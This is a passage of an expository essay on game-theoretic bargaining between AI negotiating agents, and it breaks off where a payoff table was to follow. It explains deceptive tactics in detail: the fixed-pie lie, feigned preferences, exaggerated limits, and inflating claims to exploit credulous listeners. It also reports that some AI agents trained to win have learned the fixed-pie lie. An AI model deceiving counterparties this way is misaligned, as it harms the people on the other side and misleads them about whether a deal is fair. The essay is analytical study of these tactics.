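Sometimes both sides want the same thing on an issue, and one of them can profit by pretending otherwise. Suppose a firm is buying a used machine and would gain 6 from collecting it this week. The owner needs the space and would gain 4 from early collection. If the owner's agent is the first to learn that both sides want this, it can claim that early collection would be a nuisance and "concede" it in return for a price that is 5 higher. The owner then gains 9 instead of 4, while the firm still gains 1 and may think the exchange fair.

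O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found that people used this tactic in 28% of laboratory negotiations, and some AI agents trained to win have learned it too. When only one agent uses it, the tactic shifts value from one side to the other without reducing the total. But if the firm's agent also pretends to prefer late collection, hoping to get a concession in return for giving way, the two agents will agree on late collection, which leaves the machine where it is and loses a gain of 10.

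*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) describes a more general version, the *fixed-pie lie*, in which an agent learns the other side's priorities and claims to share them. For example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every fruit at $5, while she values apples at $10 and oranges at nothing. An honest, equal deal gives each of them $20. If she claims to like all fruit equally, she can take the apples and leave him the oranges. She then gets $30, while he gets $15 and believes this is half of the total value available. The lie works partly because people tend to assume from the start that the other side's interests are opposed to their own.

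Gratch and colleagues cite a proof about agents that can only report a ranking of the issues. It shows that the fixed-pie lie is optimal under certain conditions, including that the liar knows the other side's true ranking and that the other side is honest. They also simulated all 14,400 combinations of rankings over five issues, and lying under these conditions never left the liar worse off.

A liar that misjudges the other side's priorities can hurt itself badly. Suppose A's agent wrongly believes that B weights the stocks 20/80 and reports the same weights, while B's agent honestly reports 30/70. A then appears to be the one that especially needs Y, so the formula gives it five sevenths of Y and nothing else. A's principal gets 21.4 points instead of the 70 it would have got if its agent had been honest, B's gets 50, and the total falls by almost half. The liar could ask more questions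 first, but Gratch and colleagues assume that people expect an answer for each one they give. An agent that lies too early may then have to either accept something it doesn't want or admit the lie.

The other side can also test a claim by offering the reverse deal. In the fruit example, the man could propose that he take the apples and the woman the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she wouldn't mind. He risks nothing by offering, because both deals are worth $15 to him. The test is riskier in the X and Y example. After A's agent reports 40/60, B's agent could offer A five sixths of Y instead of X and a sixth of Y, since both bundles are worth 50 by A's report. A would be reluctant to accept, because the new bundle is really worth only 25 to A. But if A did accept, B would fall from 58.3 to 41.7, so B's agent would be bluffing too, by offering a deal that B doesn't want.

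### Limiting how often an agent can make each claim

A budget of 100 points already limits lying somewhat, because an agent can overstate the importance of one issue only by understating that of another. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) show in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that a stricter budget, applied across many decisions, can remove almost all of the gain from lying.

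They begin with two people who must choose between two options. Each person's preference may be weak or strong, in either direction, with equal probability. If they disagree, the one with the stronger preference should get their way, but each would claim to feel strongly if asked. Now suppose they face two such decisions and each may claim a strong preference on only one. Each is then effectively saying which decision they care about more, and has good reason to be honest. With many decisions, each person must claim each type of preference exactly as often as they would be expected to have it.

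Under such a quota, an agent can lie only by rearranging its claims, for example by claiming to feel strongly about decision 5 and weakly about decision 9 when the reverse is true. If the agent doesn't know which decisions the other side will claim to feel strongly about, the swap only shifts its wins toward decisions it cares less about. The general proof is by contradiction. Rearranging claims doesn't change how often the other side faces each type of claim, so it doesn't change the other side's expected payoff. If the rearrangement helped the agent, the original decision rule could have been improved for one side without hurting the other, but the proof assumes a rule that cannot be improved in this way.

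The same method works for bargaining over a single price, where Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some loss is unavoidable. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's example, a seller's limit is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer's is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If they bargain over many goods at once, each agent must report each of its five possible limits on exactly a fifth of the goods. They trade a good whenever the buyer's reported limit is higher than the seller's, at the average of the two. As the number of goods grows, the share of wrong decisions goes to zero. An agent can also protect itself by being as truthful as the quota allows, which gets it close to its target payoff whatever the other side does.

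Some false reports remain, because an agent's true limits rarely match the quota exactly. The share of decisions affected falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions would cut it to about a tenth. In *A note on linked bargaining*, Cohn designed a refined version for two bargainers in which the loss shrinks exponentially. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the original paper, but the main theorem still holds.

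The conditions are demanding. The decisions must be numerous and similar, and each side's values must be independent of the other's and independent across decisions. Each side's total value must be the sum of its values for the separate decisions, so a deal on one good cannot make another more or less useful. Each side must know its own values without needing the other's information. If the decisions are spread over time, both sides must be patient.

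Participation must also be all or nothing. A seller whose limit happened to be high on every one of 500 goods would lose by taking part, so Jackson and Sonnenschein let either side withdraw from the whole package after the reports. If agents could withdraw from individual deals, they could lie selectively and then back out of deals that went badly.

Finally, whoever sets the quotas must know how often each value really occurs. Two large firms whose agents settle thousands of routine supply orders might have good enough records, but each firm would then have a reason to distort them. The firms winding up their joint venture could not use the method, because they will divide it only once and have no history to base quotas on.

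## Theory of unverifiable claims, and when they still inform

The sealed-offer game doesn't include conversation, but negotiating agents talk before and between their offers. Most of what they say about their limits is *cheap talk*, meaning claims that anyone can make freely, that bind nobody and that cannot be checked. Suppose a buyer's agent says that its principal can't pay more than 85. If sellers' agents lowered their prices whenever they heard this, every buyer's agent would say it, whatever its limit, and sellers would learn nothing from it.

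Economists call this outcome a *babbling equilibrium*. The listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to choose one over another. The messages then carry no information, so the listener is right to ignore them. Every game of cheap talk has such an equilibrium. It may also have a more informative one, depending on how far the two sides' interests agree. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if the interests are identical, but neither side can do better than it would under babbling if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Bargainers fall in between, because they disagree about the price but both lose if a worthwhile deal fails.

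### Vague messages can be honest

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what a speaker can reveal when its interests only partly align with the listener's. Suppose a factory's agent tells a supplier's agent how many units the factory will need, which could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The supplier wants to reserve exactly that much capacity, while the factory wants 10 extra units as a safety margin. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. The supplier can't trust exact figures, because if it did, a factory that needed 50 would say 60.

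The factory can, however, truthfully say whether its need is below or above 30. The supplier then reserves the middle of the range it is told, which is 15 or 65. A factory that needs 20 would like 30, and 15 is closer to that than 65, so its agent says the need is low. A factory that needs 40 would like 50, so its agent says the need is high. The factory's agent is honest in both cases because the only possible lie would move the reservation by 50 units, which is further than the factory wants.

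Sobel and Crawford showed that every informative equilibrium in their model has this form, in which the speaker reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The figures for the factory follow from a version of their model that Kartik also uses in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008). If the factory wanted a margin of only 5, its agent could use three honest messages. If it wanted 25 or more, the supplier would learn nothing from any message.

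### Saying "keen" before the offers

In a price negotiation, an agent that seems too reluctant may lose the deal. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, used this risk to show that even claims about willingness to trade can be informative. They added a round of talk to the sealed-offer game, in which each agent says whether it is "keen" or "not keen" before both submit their prices. Some agents have little to lose by talking first, because they know they would not trade without it. Ausubel and colleagues point out that in the linear equilibrium without talk, at least one side knows it will not trade in 7 out of 16 cases.

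The following equilibrium shows how the talk works. Its numbers come from solving the game for limits spread evenly from 0 to 1, and are not Farrell and Gibbons's own. Buyers with limits above 0.777 say "keen", as do sellers with limits below 0.223. Everyone else says "not keen". What happens next depends on the two messages:

- If both are keen, they trade at 0.5.
- If only one is keen, they submit sealed offers, but each now takes the other's message into account, and the price moves against the keen side.
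- If neither is keen, both make offers that are sure to fail, as in the equilibrium where nobody trades.

| Buyer's limit | Average gain if it says "keen" | Average gain if it says "not keen" | Average gain without talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.184 | 0.132 | 0.211 |
| 0.6 | 0.022 | 0.066 | 0.061 |

A buyer with a limit of 0.9 that hid its eagerness would pay a keen seller about 0.31 instead of 0.5, but it would lose every deal with sellers who also say "not keen". If it says "keen", it trades with about 60% of those sellers at an average price of 0.70, and these deals are worth more to it than the discount. A buyer with a limit of 0.6 has no such deals to lose, because a "not keen" seller facing a keen buyer asks for at least 0.66, so it says "not keen" and takes the better price from keen sellers. Backus, Blake and Tadelis, in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap Talk Signaling*, found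 a similar trade-off among online sellers, whose round-number listings attracted lower offers but were more likely to sell.

Talk changes which deals go through. A buyer with a limit of 0.9 and a seller with a limit of 0.7 would not trade in the linear equilibrium without talk, but here the buyer says it is keen and they trade at about 0.74. A buyer at 0.75 and a seller at 0.25, however, both say "not keen" and lose a surplus of 0.5 that they would have secured without talk. Overall, the share of worthwhile deals made falls from 56% to 52%, and the average surplus falls from 0.141 to 0.130. No form of cheap talk could raise the average surplus above 0.141, because the linear equilibrium already achieves the second best when limits are uniformly distributed.

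Talk can help more when the silent equilibria fall short of the second best, as they usually do for other distributions. *Pre-play communication in two-person sealed-bid double auctions* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1989) studies how talk enlarges the set of equilibria. Agents can ignore the messages, so every equilibrium of the silent game survives. They can also use the messages to decide which sealed-offer equilibrium to play, which creates new equilibria. According to a review of *Ex ante efficient, ex post individually rational trade*, Matthews and Postlewaite conjectured that one of these equilibria achieves the second best. But others are worse than silence, and agents that can talk have to coordinate on one equilibrium from a larger set.

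### When one side sets the price

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, proved that when a seller posts a price for a single good and the buyer can only accept or refuse it, cheap talk beforehand cannot make either side better off on average. This holds even if both the buyer's value and the seller's cost are private.

In their example, the buyer values the good at $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65%. The seller's cost is $40 with probability 40% and otherwise zero. Without talk, the seller always charges $50, and the average surplus is $14.40. If a buyer with a value of $50 says "B" and the others say "A", the seller charges $50 after hearing "B". After "A", it charges $100 if its cost is $40 and $10 if its cost is zero. Every worthwhile deal then goes through, the average surplus rises to $18.30, and both sides gain.

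The scheme fails because the buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by saying "B" but would gain $24 on average by saying "A". The seller anticipates this and ignores the message.

In Farrell and Gibbons's game, a buyer's agent that says "not keen" may cause the negotiation to collapse, because a deal requires compatible offers from both sides. A buyer faces no such penalty when the seller sets the price alone. That seller will still try to sell whenever it expects a profit, so it cannot credibly threaten to punish reluctance by walking away. A claim of reluctance therefore informs the seller only if it puts the deal at risk, and some of the deals at risk will be lost.

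### Ranking issues instead of describing one

Agents can make more credible claims when a deal covers several issues, because they can rank them. An agent could call every issue important, but if it says that delivery matters *more* than the payment date, it strengthens its case on delivery only by weakening its case on the payment date. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) compares this to a professor recommending students. Employers may disregard a professor who praises every student, but believe that professor's ranking.

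Whether a ranking is credible in a negotiation depends on whether the issues are settled together. In an example from *Cheap talk comparisons in multi-issue bargaining* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2003), country A offers country B some land in each of two border regions. A values land in the two regions equally, but only B knows how much it values the land in each. If B can accept or refuse each offer separately, it has a reason to misstate which region it values more, because A will offer less in the region B names, where B is more likely to accept a small offer.

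If B must accept or refuse both offers as a package, A can make the package attractive while giving up the least land by offering land where B values it most, so B wants A to know which region that is. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's numerical example, the countries agree on both regions 25% of the time when they settle them separately. Packaging the offers raises this to 60.7%. If B also tells A which region it prefers, A offers 92% of the land there and none in the other region, and the chance of agreement rises to about 70%. (Chakraborty and Harbaugh report 72.4%, but the offer they derive implies 70.3%.) Their formulas also imply that, compared with packaging alone, telling A this preference raises A's average gain from 0.53 to 0.76 and B's from 0.13 to 0.16.

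In the joint-venture example, firm A gained by exaggerating its interest in stock Y because firm B especially wanted Y, so A could charge B for giving it up. Country A, however, cares equally about both regions, so country B can't gain by pretending to prefer the region it values less. In their 2007 paper, Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that rankings stay credible if the known differences between the issues are small, but often break down if the differences are large. This is a problem because integrative trades are often most valuable when the two sides' priorities differ sharply. Having many issues helps, since some of them are likely to be similar enough to compare. When there are many issues and they are all alike, a full ranking reveals almost everything the speaker knows.

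The timing of a stated preference can also matter. In another of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a car dealer has one car, either red or blue, and the buyer says which colour it prefers before learning which one the dealer has. A dealer with a car of the preferred colour cuts the price from $46 to $40, because half of the buyers who want that colour won't pay more than $40. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9 and the buyer's average gain from $0.50 to $2. If buyers already knew that the car was red, even those who preferred blue would have a reason to claim to prefer red. Even when buyers don't know the colour, an enthusiastic buyer would do just as well by lying, so the result depends on buyers telling the truth when they gain nothing by it.

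An honest comparison can hurt the agent that makes it. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser construct a case in which a seller with two goods asks the buyer which one it values more, then sets its prices. The buyer answers truthfully, and the seller's average profit rises from $335 to $339 while the buyer's average gain falls from $15 to $11. The buyer can't avoid this by staying silent, because the seller can announce that it will treat silence as a particular answer.

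### Exaggeration that listeners can undo

The discussion so far has assumed that lying brings no penalty and takes no effort. In practice, an agent or its principal may be penalized if an audit exposes a false claim, or may have to work to falsify records. Kartik shows that such penalties or effort can make exaggeration predictable enough for listeners to correct for it.

If the factory now wants a margin of 25 units, the supplier would learn nothing from cheap talk. But if a false claim costs the factory the square of the exaggeration, Kartik's formulas imply that a factory that needs 50 units claims to need 74. The supplier expects this and reserves 50. A higher claim would win the factory more capacity, but not enough to justify the extra cost of lying. A truthful claim of 50 would win it too little, because the supplier would take that to mean a need of only 28.

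The factory therefore bears the cost of lying, yet the supplier still learns its exact need, which it could not do when lying was free. Factories whose exact need the supplier can work out always exaggerate by less than 25 units, and doubling the cost of lying would halve that limit. If needs had no lower or upper bound, every factory could exaggerate by the same amount, like the sellers who always add 15 to their limits.

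This is the best theoretical case that two bluffs can cancel out. If both agents' claims about their limits worked this way, each could discount the other's claim by the right amount, and together they could find every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would not rule this out, because it assumes that agents can misstate their limits without penalty. But this discounting fails in several realistic situations.

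A ceiling on claims can make the highest ones less informative. In the example, no factory can claim to need more than 100 units. Factories that need more than about 66 all claim 100, and the supplier reserves 83 for each of them. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) showed that listeners can decode every claim if there is no upper bound, but Kartik found that with a bound, some speakers at the top always make the same claim. A seller's agent may face a similar ceiling at the price of a new machine, since nobody would believe that a used one was worth more. Sellers with the highest limits would then be the hardest to tell apart. They also have the least surplus to share, so a small misjudgement by the buyer can easily end the deal.

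Discounting also fails if listeners can't tell how much a particular speaker exaggerates, as with the sellers who all claimed a limit of 95 when it was true for only half of them. If buyers discount every claim by the average exaggeration, the truthful sellers lose their deals.

Finally, some listeners may discount claims by the wrong amount, or not at all. Kartik and colleagues found that speakers may inflate their claims because a listener might be credulous, even when lying has no other downside for them. The speaker stops exaggerating when a credulous listener would overreact by more than the speaker wants. Sophisticated listeners still decode the claim, but credulous ones are deceived. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, also found inflated claims and biased decisions when the listener may be naive, although more information gets through than if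 everyone were known to be sophisticated.

In a price negotiation, discounting the other side's claim by too little or too much can prevent a deal. Suppose a seller's agent with a limit of 80 adds the usual 15 and claims 95, and the buyer's limit is 88. If the buyer's agent subtracts only 5, it concludes that the seller needs 90 and walks away. If it subtracts 25, it concludes that the seller would take 70 and makes a final offer of 75, which the seller's agent refuses. Either way, the principals lose a surplus of 8.

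## Theory of delay, deadlines and bargaining at machine speed

An agent whose stated limit can't be verified may be able to prove it by waiting. In the simplest theory of bargaining over time, however, neither side waits. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two bargainers who know each other's limits and take turns proposing how to split the surplus, for as many turns as they like. Both are impatient, so a gain one turn later is worth only a fraction δ of its value now.

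Suppose that whoever makes a proposal can get a share x. A bargainer that refuses a proposal makes the next one, so refusing is worth δx to it. The proposer offers exactly that much and keeps the rest:

1 − x = δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ).

If each turn of delay shrinks the gains by 10%, the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the first proposer gets 52.6%. The other side accepts immediately because it could not do better by refusing, so the potential loss from waiting determines the shares even though neither side waits. As the turns get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches 50/50.

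Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, point out that even when offers are very frequent, each side's share in this model depends on how quickly it replies relative to the other. By their formula, if one agent needs one second to make a counteroffer and the other needs three, the faster agent gets three quarters of the surplus, no matter how little a second matters to either principal.

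### Waiting as proof of a low limit

Suppose both agents know that the owner of the used machine would accept as little as 80, but only the firm's agent knows whether the firm would pay up to 100 or only up to 88. If the owner's agent also knew, quick offers would lead them to split the gain equally, at a price of 90 or 84. A firm with a limit of 100 would therefore like the owner's agent to think its limit is 88, so the owner's agent has no reason to believe an agent that just says its limit is 88.

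Waiting is more convincing because a firm with more to gain loses more by waiting. Suppose the owner's agent opens at 90. A firm with a limit of 100 accepts and gains 10. A firm with a limit of 88 refuses, stays silent for a while and then offers 84. The firm with the higher limit could copy this and gain 16 instead of 10, but it would also have to wait. The silence deters copying if it reduces the value of a gain by at least 37.5%. If each day of delay reduces the gains by 1%, that takes 47 days. The owner and the firm with the lower limit then gain 2.5 each instead of 4, so the delay destroys 3 of the 8 in surplus.

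*Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) found equilibria of this kind and showed that the delay does not vanish as the minimum time between offers becomes small. The 47 days depend on how much each day of delay costs the principals, not on how fast their agents can reply. The figures are an illustration based on Admati and Perry's model, and they require the owner's agent to think a limit of 100 likely enough.

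Ausubel and colleagues explain why the silence is hard to justify. As soon as it begins, the owner's agent can infer that the firm's limit is 88, and both sides would gain by settling at 84 immediately. But if they could settle immediately, a firm with a limit of 100 would fall silent too. The equilibrium therefore holds only if the firm's agent can make itself unreachable until the time is up.

Bargainers also can't prove anything by waiting if the cost of waiting doesn't depend on what they stand to gain. Cramton (1991), in *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, discusses an earlier model by Perry in which each round costs a bargainer a fixed sum. The side with the lower cost makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the parties trade immediately or not at all.

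Cramton combined the two kinds of cost in an example where the seller's limit is known to be 0 and the buyer's can be anywhere from 0 to 1. With discounting alone, delay destroys 18.7% of the surplus. If both sides also pay equal fees for their bargaining time, roughly a third of buyers trade at once and a third trade late. The rest walk away immediately, because proving their limit would cost more than their share of the gains. As the fees grow relative to discounting, the loss rises to 22.2%.

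### When rapid offers bring quick deals

The economist Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its market power if it could change its price often enough. This idea, now called the *Coase conjecture*, also applies to a negotiation in which a seller whose limit is known makes repeated offers to a buyer whose limit is hidden.

The seller's agent can try to make eager buyers pay more by starting high and lowering its price after each refusal, which economists call *screening*. But the buyer's agent expects a lower price after a refusal, and if the next offer is only a moment away, it loses almost nothing by waiting. Even eager buyers then refuse high prices, so the seller's agent has to start low, and the two sides agree almost immediately.

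Ausubel and colleagues give figures for a seller with a limit of 0 and a buyer whose limit may be anywhere from 0 to 1, when both discount the future by 10% a year. A seller that makes one offer a week opens at 4.2% of the buyer's highest possible limit, and one that makes an offer every day opens at 1.63%. The same model implies that a seller's agent making an offer every second would open at about 0.006%. Almost no surplus would be lost, but the buyer would get nearly all of it.

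The Coase conjecture holds under mild conditions if every possible buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least some minimum. If the buyer's limit may be arbitrarily close to the seller's, the conjecture still holds when the buyer's agent judges each price on its own, without regard to past offers. If the agent does consider past offers, there are other equilibria in which the seller's agent holds its price near 0.5 and lowers it very slowly, because a hasty cut would convince buyers that the price was about to collapse. Faster offers make that collapse more severe, which gives the seller's agent a stronger reason not to start it. In the extreme case, buyers with limits below 0.5 wait so long that a quarter of the surplus disappears.

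### Why speed does not solve the problem of two hidden limits

The Coase argument assumes that the seller has no private information. If the seller's limit is also private, a high price may come from a seller that can't go lower or from an eager seller that will soon cut it, and eager sellers have a reason to pretend they can't go lower.

Ausubel and colleagues describe equilibria in which the chance of any trade shrinks towards zero as the time between offers does. In these equilibria, rapid offers leave a seller with almost no profit once it has revealed that its limit is the lowest possible, so such a seller would gain a great deal by posing as one with a higher limit. Sellers with higher limits must therefore wait an extremely long time to set themselves apart. But other equilibria of the same game come arbitrarily close to the second best, which is the best that a voluntary scheme can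 do. With faster offers, the result could therefore be almost anything between no trade and the second best.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers delay as well as failed deals. If both sides discount at the same rate, waiting until a deal is worth 60% of its original value leaves them as well off, on average, as a 60% chance of an immediate deal. With limits spread evenly over the same range, the agents therefore lose at least 16% of the surplus on average, however many offers they exchange. All of this loss may come from delay. In Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992), every worthwhile deal eventually goes through, but only after a delay that reduces its value, so a count of failed deals would show no loss.

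The scheme that achieves the second best in the uniform case involves no waiting. The parties trade immediately or not at all, and they sometimes walk away from gains that both know exist. Cramton (1984), in *Two Papers on Sequential Bargaining*, considered this unrealistic for bargainers who cannot make binding agreements, since they would simply start talking again. It may be more realistic for software. A platform could accept one sealed offer from each agent and then permanently close the negotiation, although it could not stop the principals from meeting elsewhere. (This application is an inference and does not come from Cramton's paper.)

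### A war of attrition between stubborn agents

Agents may also waste surplus when they know each other's limits but not how stubborn the other is. In Abreu and Gul's model of this case, a stubborn bargainer always demands the same share and never accepts less. A flexible one can give way but may pretend to be stubborn in the hope that the other side will give way first. An AI agent would be stubborn in this sense if its instructions fixed a demand and forbade any concession.

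Suppose each agent demands 60% of the surplus. The demands add up to 120%, so at least one agent has to give way. Abreu and Gul show that when offers are frequent, an agent that reveals that it is flexible while the other may still be stubborn has to accept the other's demand almost at once. The negotiation therefore becomes a *war of attrition*, in which each agent holds out, waiting for the other to give up.

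Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, derives how fast the agents give way. Call the demand a and the discount rate r. An agent that gives way gets 1 − a, here 0.4. If it waits a little longer, it loses interest on that amount at rate r. But if the other agent gives way in the meantime, which happens at rate λ, it gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, an improvement of 2a − 1. In equilibrium the agent must be indifferent between waiting and giving way:

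r(1 − a) = λ(2a − 1), so λ = r(1 − a)/(2a − 1).

With a = 0.6, λ is 2r. If delay reduces the gains by 1% per day, each agent has about a 2% chance of giving way on any day.

A flexible agent would earn 0.4 by conceding at the start, and because it is indifferent between conceding and holding out, it expects 0.4 either way. Two flexible agents therefore expect a total of 0.8, and a fifth of the surplus is lost. Higher demands waste more of the surplus. If both agents demand 75%, each expects 25% and half of it is lost.

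Almost all of this loss comes from delay. If stubborn agents are rare, the first concession comes after 25 days on average. The agents fail to agree only if both are stubborn, which would happen once in 10,000 negotiations if 1% of agents were stubborn. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) found that people in a laboratory version of the game did imitate the stubborn types.

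### When the loss disappears

The example assumes that both sides are equally impatient. If one is more impatient, it has a good reason to give way immediately.

As the days pass without a concession, each agent becomes more confident that the other is stubborn. In equilibrium, both must become certain at the same moment. If one agent's stubbornness became certain first, a flexible opponent would surrender at that point, so the first agent would have held out a little longer instead of conceding just before. When one side is more impatient, the patient agent has to concede at a faster rate to keep the impatient one willing to wait, so the patient agent's reputation for stubbornness also grows faster. The impatient agent can keep up only by conceding at the start with some probability, because it then looks more stubborn if it doesn't concede.

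Levin's formulas show how much this helps. Suppose 1% of agents are stubborn, both agents demand 60%, and one agent loses value from delay twice as fast as the other. The more impatient agent then concedes at the start 90% of the time, and two flexible agents lose only 2% of the surplus. If the rates differ by just 10%, the more impatient agent concedes at the start 34% of the time, and two flexible agents lose 13%.

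Abreu and Gul proved that the loss vanishes as stubborn agents become rarer, provided that they become rare at similar rates on both sides. One of two further conditions must also hold:

- **The sides are not exactly balanced.** A difference in their impatience or in their possible demands is usually enough for one side to give way at once.
- **Stubborn agents might make many different demands.** Flexible agents then choose demands that add up to almost exactly 100%, and the more patient side gets the larger share.

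The 60% example is an exception if stubborn agents always demand 60% and both sides are equally impatient. A fifth of the surplus is then lost, no matter how rare stubborn agents are.

Two copies of the same model with similar instructions might come close to this exception, because they could well make the same demand. Their principals' costs of delay would rarely be identical, but a small difference removes most of the loss only if stubborn agents are extremely rare. This is also an inference, because Abreu and Gul did not study AI agents.

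### Faster messages, turn limits and deadlines

The same theory suggests that faster messages would not remove the loss from a war of attrition. Abreu and Gul proved that once both sides can make offers frequently, the order and exact timing of the offers no longer matter. The share lost in the symmetric example doesn't depend on r either. If delay shrinks the surplus by 1% a day, the agents hold out for 25 days on average, and if it shrinks the surplus by 1% a second, they hold out for 25 seconds, but they lose a fifth of the surplus in both cases. The number of rounds, which Liang and Xu reported for language-model agents, is therefore a poor measure of lost value unless we also know how much each round shrinks the surplus.

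If principals lose almost nothing from each second of delay, their agents have to stall for longer to have the same effect. Two agents that exchanged one message a second while their principals lost 1% a day would send over two million messages before one gave way. The principals would probably cut them off long before that, and the risk of breakdown would then replace delay.

A negotiator can prove a claim by accepting a risk of breakdown, just as it can by waiting. The firm with a limit of 88 could accept a 37.5% risk of losing the machine instead of staying silent for 47 days. A firm with a limit of 100 would not take that risk to get a lower price, and the expected loss would be the same as from waiting.

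Suppose instead that every message carries a 1% risk that a principal or the platform will end the negotiation. This risk acts like a discount rate of 1% per message. In the 60% example, each agent has about a 2% chance of giving way per message, and about one negotiation in five ends without a deal. The number of messages matters here because each one adds to the risk.

A fixed deadline works differently. If waiting costs nothing until the last turn, a flexible agent has no reason to give way earlier. Suppose that on the last turn both agents choose at the same moment whether to insist on 60% or give way, and that they split the surplus equally if both give way. This is a game of chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each agent gives way 80% of the time, so 4% of negotiations end in an impasse. If both demand 75%, each gives way half of the time and 25% end in an impasse. In general, the share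 lost is (2a − 1)², compared with 2a − 1 in the open-ended war of attrition. A deadline could therefore reduce the total waste even though it causes more deals to fail. (The calculation is an illustration that ignores stubborn agents, who would cause further failures.)

A turn limit can also make things worse. If the agents alternate offers, one of them makes the last offer, which the other must take or leave. In the earlier example, the seller has a known limit of 0 and the buyer's limit may be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the seller's agent makes the last offer, it asks for 0.5, half of the buyers refuse, and a quarter of the surplus is lost. The agent can hold to that price because the negotiation then ends. The Coase conjecture suggests that without a turn limit, it would have to cut its price almost immediately, and nearly every deal would go through.

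### Computing costs and waiting rivals

Even if the principals are in no hurry, the agents' computing costs money. A message costs about the same to produce whether the buyer's limit is 100 or 88, so paying for many messages would not reveal the buyer's true limit. Computing costs therefore resemble the flat fees in Perry's model. If they were the only cost of delay, negotiations would in theory be short. The side with cheaper computing would make one final offer, and the other would accept it or leave.

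Perry's result gives the whole advantage to the side with the lower cost, however small the difference. A fraction of a cent per message seems unlikely to decide the price of an industrial machine. Cramton's 1991 model supports this doubt, since even slight discounting restores a nearly equal split if it outweighs the difference in fees.

Competition from rivals is more like discounting. If another buyer may take the machine, a firm with a limit of 100 has more to lose by waiting than a firm with a limit of 88, so willingness to wait is evidence of a low limit. The loss to the economy may be smaller than the loss to the firm, because a rival that buys the machine gains from it too.

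However, Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows that being able to break off the negotiation and sell on the open market can leave a seller worse off. This threat can make it harder for a buyer with a low limit to prove that limit by waiting. In equilibrium, buyers with high limits then no longer always accept the seller's first offer.

### Whether deliberate waste can improve trade

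Waiting makes a claim believable by destroying value. A platform might instead destroy money, by charging the buyer more than it pays the seller and letting neither benefit from the difference. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, examined when this *money burning* could leave traders better off.

Burning money can't help in schemes of the kind Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, where honesty is each side's best policy on average, given what it believes about the other. Earlier work had shown how to turn any such scheme that burns money into one that makes the same deals without burning any and leaves the traders at least as well off in total.

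Babaioff and colleagues therefore turned to a stricter kind of scheme, in which each side does best by reporting its limit honestly, whatever the other side reports. If the scheme burns no money, it amounts to a fixed price, possibly drawn at random. No single price allows a deal both when the buyer will pay at most 2 and the seller will accept no less than 1, and when those limits are 10 and 9.

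A scheme can't simply guarantee both of these deals. Suppose the buyer with a limit of 10 meets the seller with a limit of 1. The buyer could claim a limit of 2, and the seller could claim a limit of 9. To keep both agents honest, the scheme must charge the buyer no more than 2 and pay the seller at least 9, so somebody would have to cover a difference of at least 7.

Babaioff and colleagues avoid this deficit by letting some deals go through only with a certain probability and burning money in others. For some distributions of limits, the buyer and the seller each gain more than under any fixed price, by a factor that can be arbitrarily large. For other distributions, though, even these schemes secure only a tiny fraction of the first best, even if the burned money counts as a gain. Liu and colleagues' result guarantees half of the first best without burning money, but under the less strict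 requirement.

Money burning is therefore useful only if honesty must be safe whatever the other agent does. A platform hosting unfamiliar AI agents might want that protection, since the less strict schemes work only if each agent expects the other to be honest and has roughly correct beliefs about its limit.

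## Theory of delegation, and the choice of a tough agent

So far, each agent has had the same limit and impatience as its principal. But a principal chooses what to tell its agent, and may gain by sending one that is less willing to compromise than the principal is.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) makes the classic argument that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its freedom. In its example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to convince the seller that it will pay no more than $16,000. The claim is false, so the buyer has no good evidence for it, but it can make the claim true through an enforceable bet with a third party that it will forfeit $5,000 if it pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to it. Once the seller has seen the bet, it can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

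An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the directors can't meet again for several months. The agent's *mandate*, meaning the instructions that fix what it may accept, now works like a limit, although the buyer's true limit is still $20,000. The agent can truthfully say that it can't pay more. A rule against false statements therefore wouldn't prevent this tactic, and a rule that made agents disclose their mandates would help it. Only a rule that also covered the principals' limits would reveal that the buyer could pay more.

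### When both principals send a tough agent

Take the used machine again, with limits of 100 and 80, and suppose that both sides know these limits. The firm can send a flexible agent, or a tough one that may pay no more than 84. The owner can also send a flexible agent, or a tough one that may accept no less than 96. Two flexible agents settle at 90. A tough agent gets its price from a flexible one, and so takes 80% of the surplus. Two tough agents can't agree. As shares of the surplus, with the firm's first, the results are:

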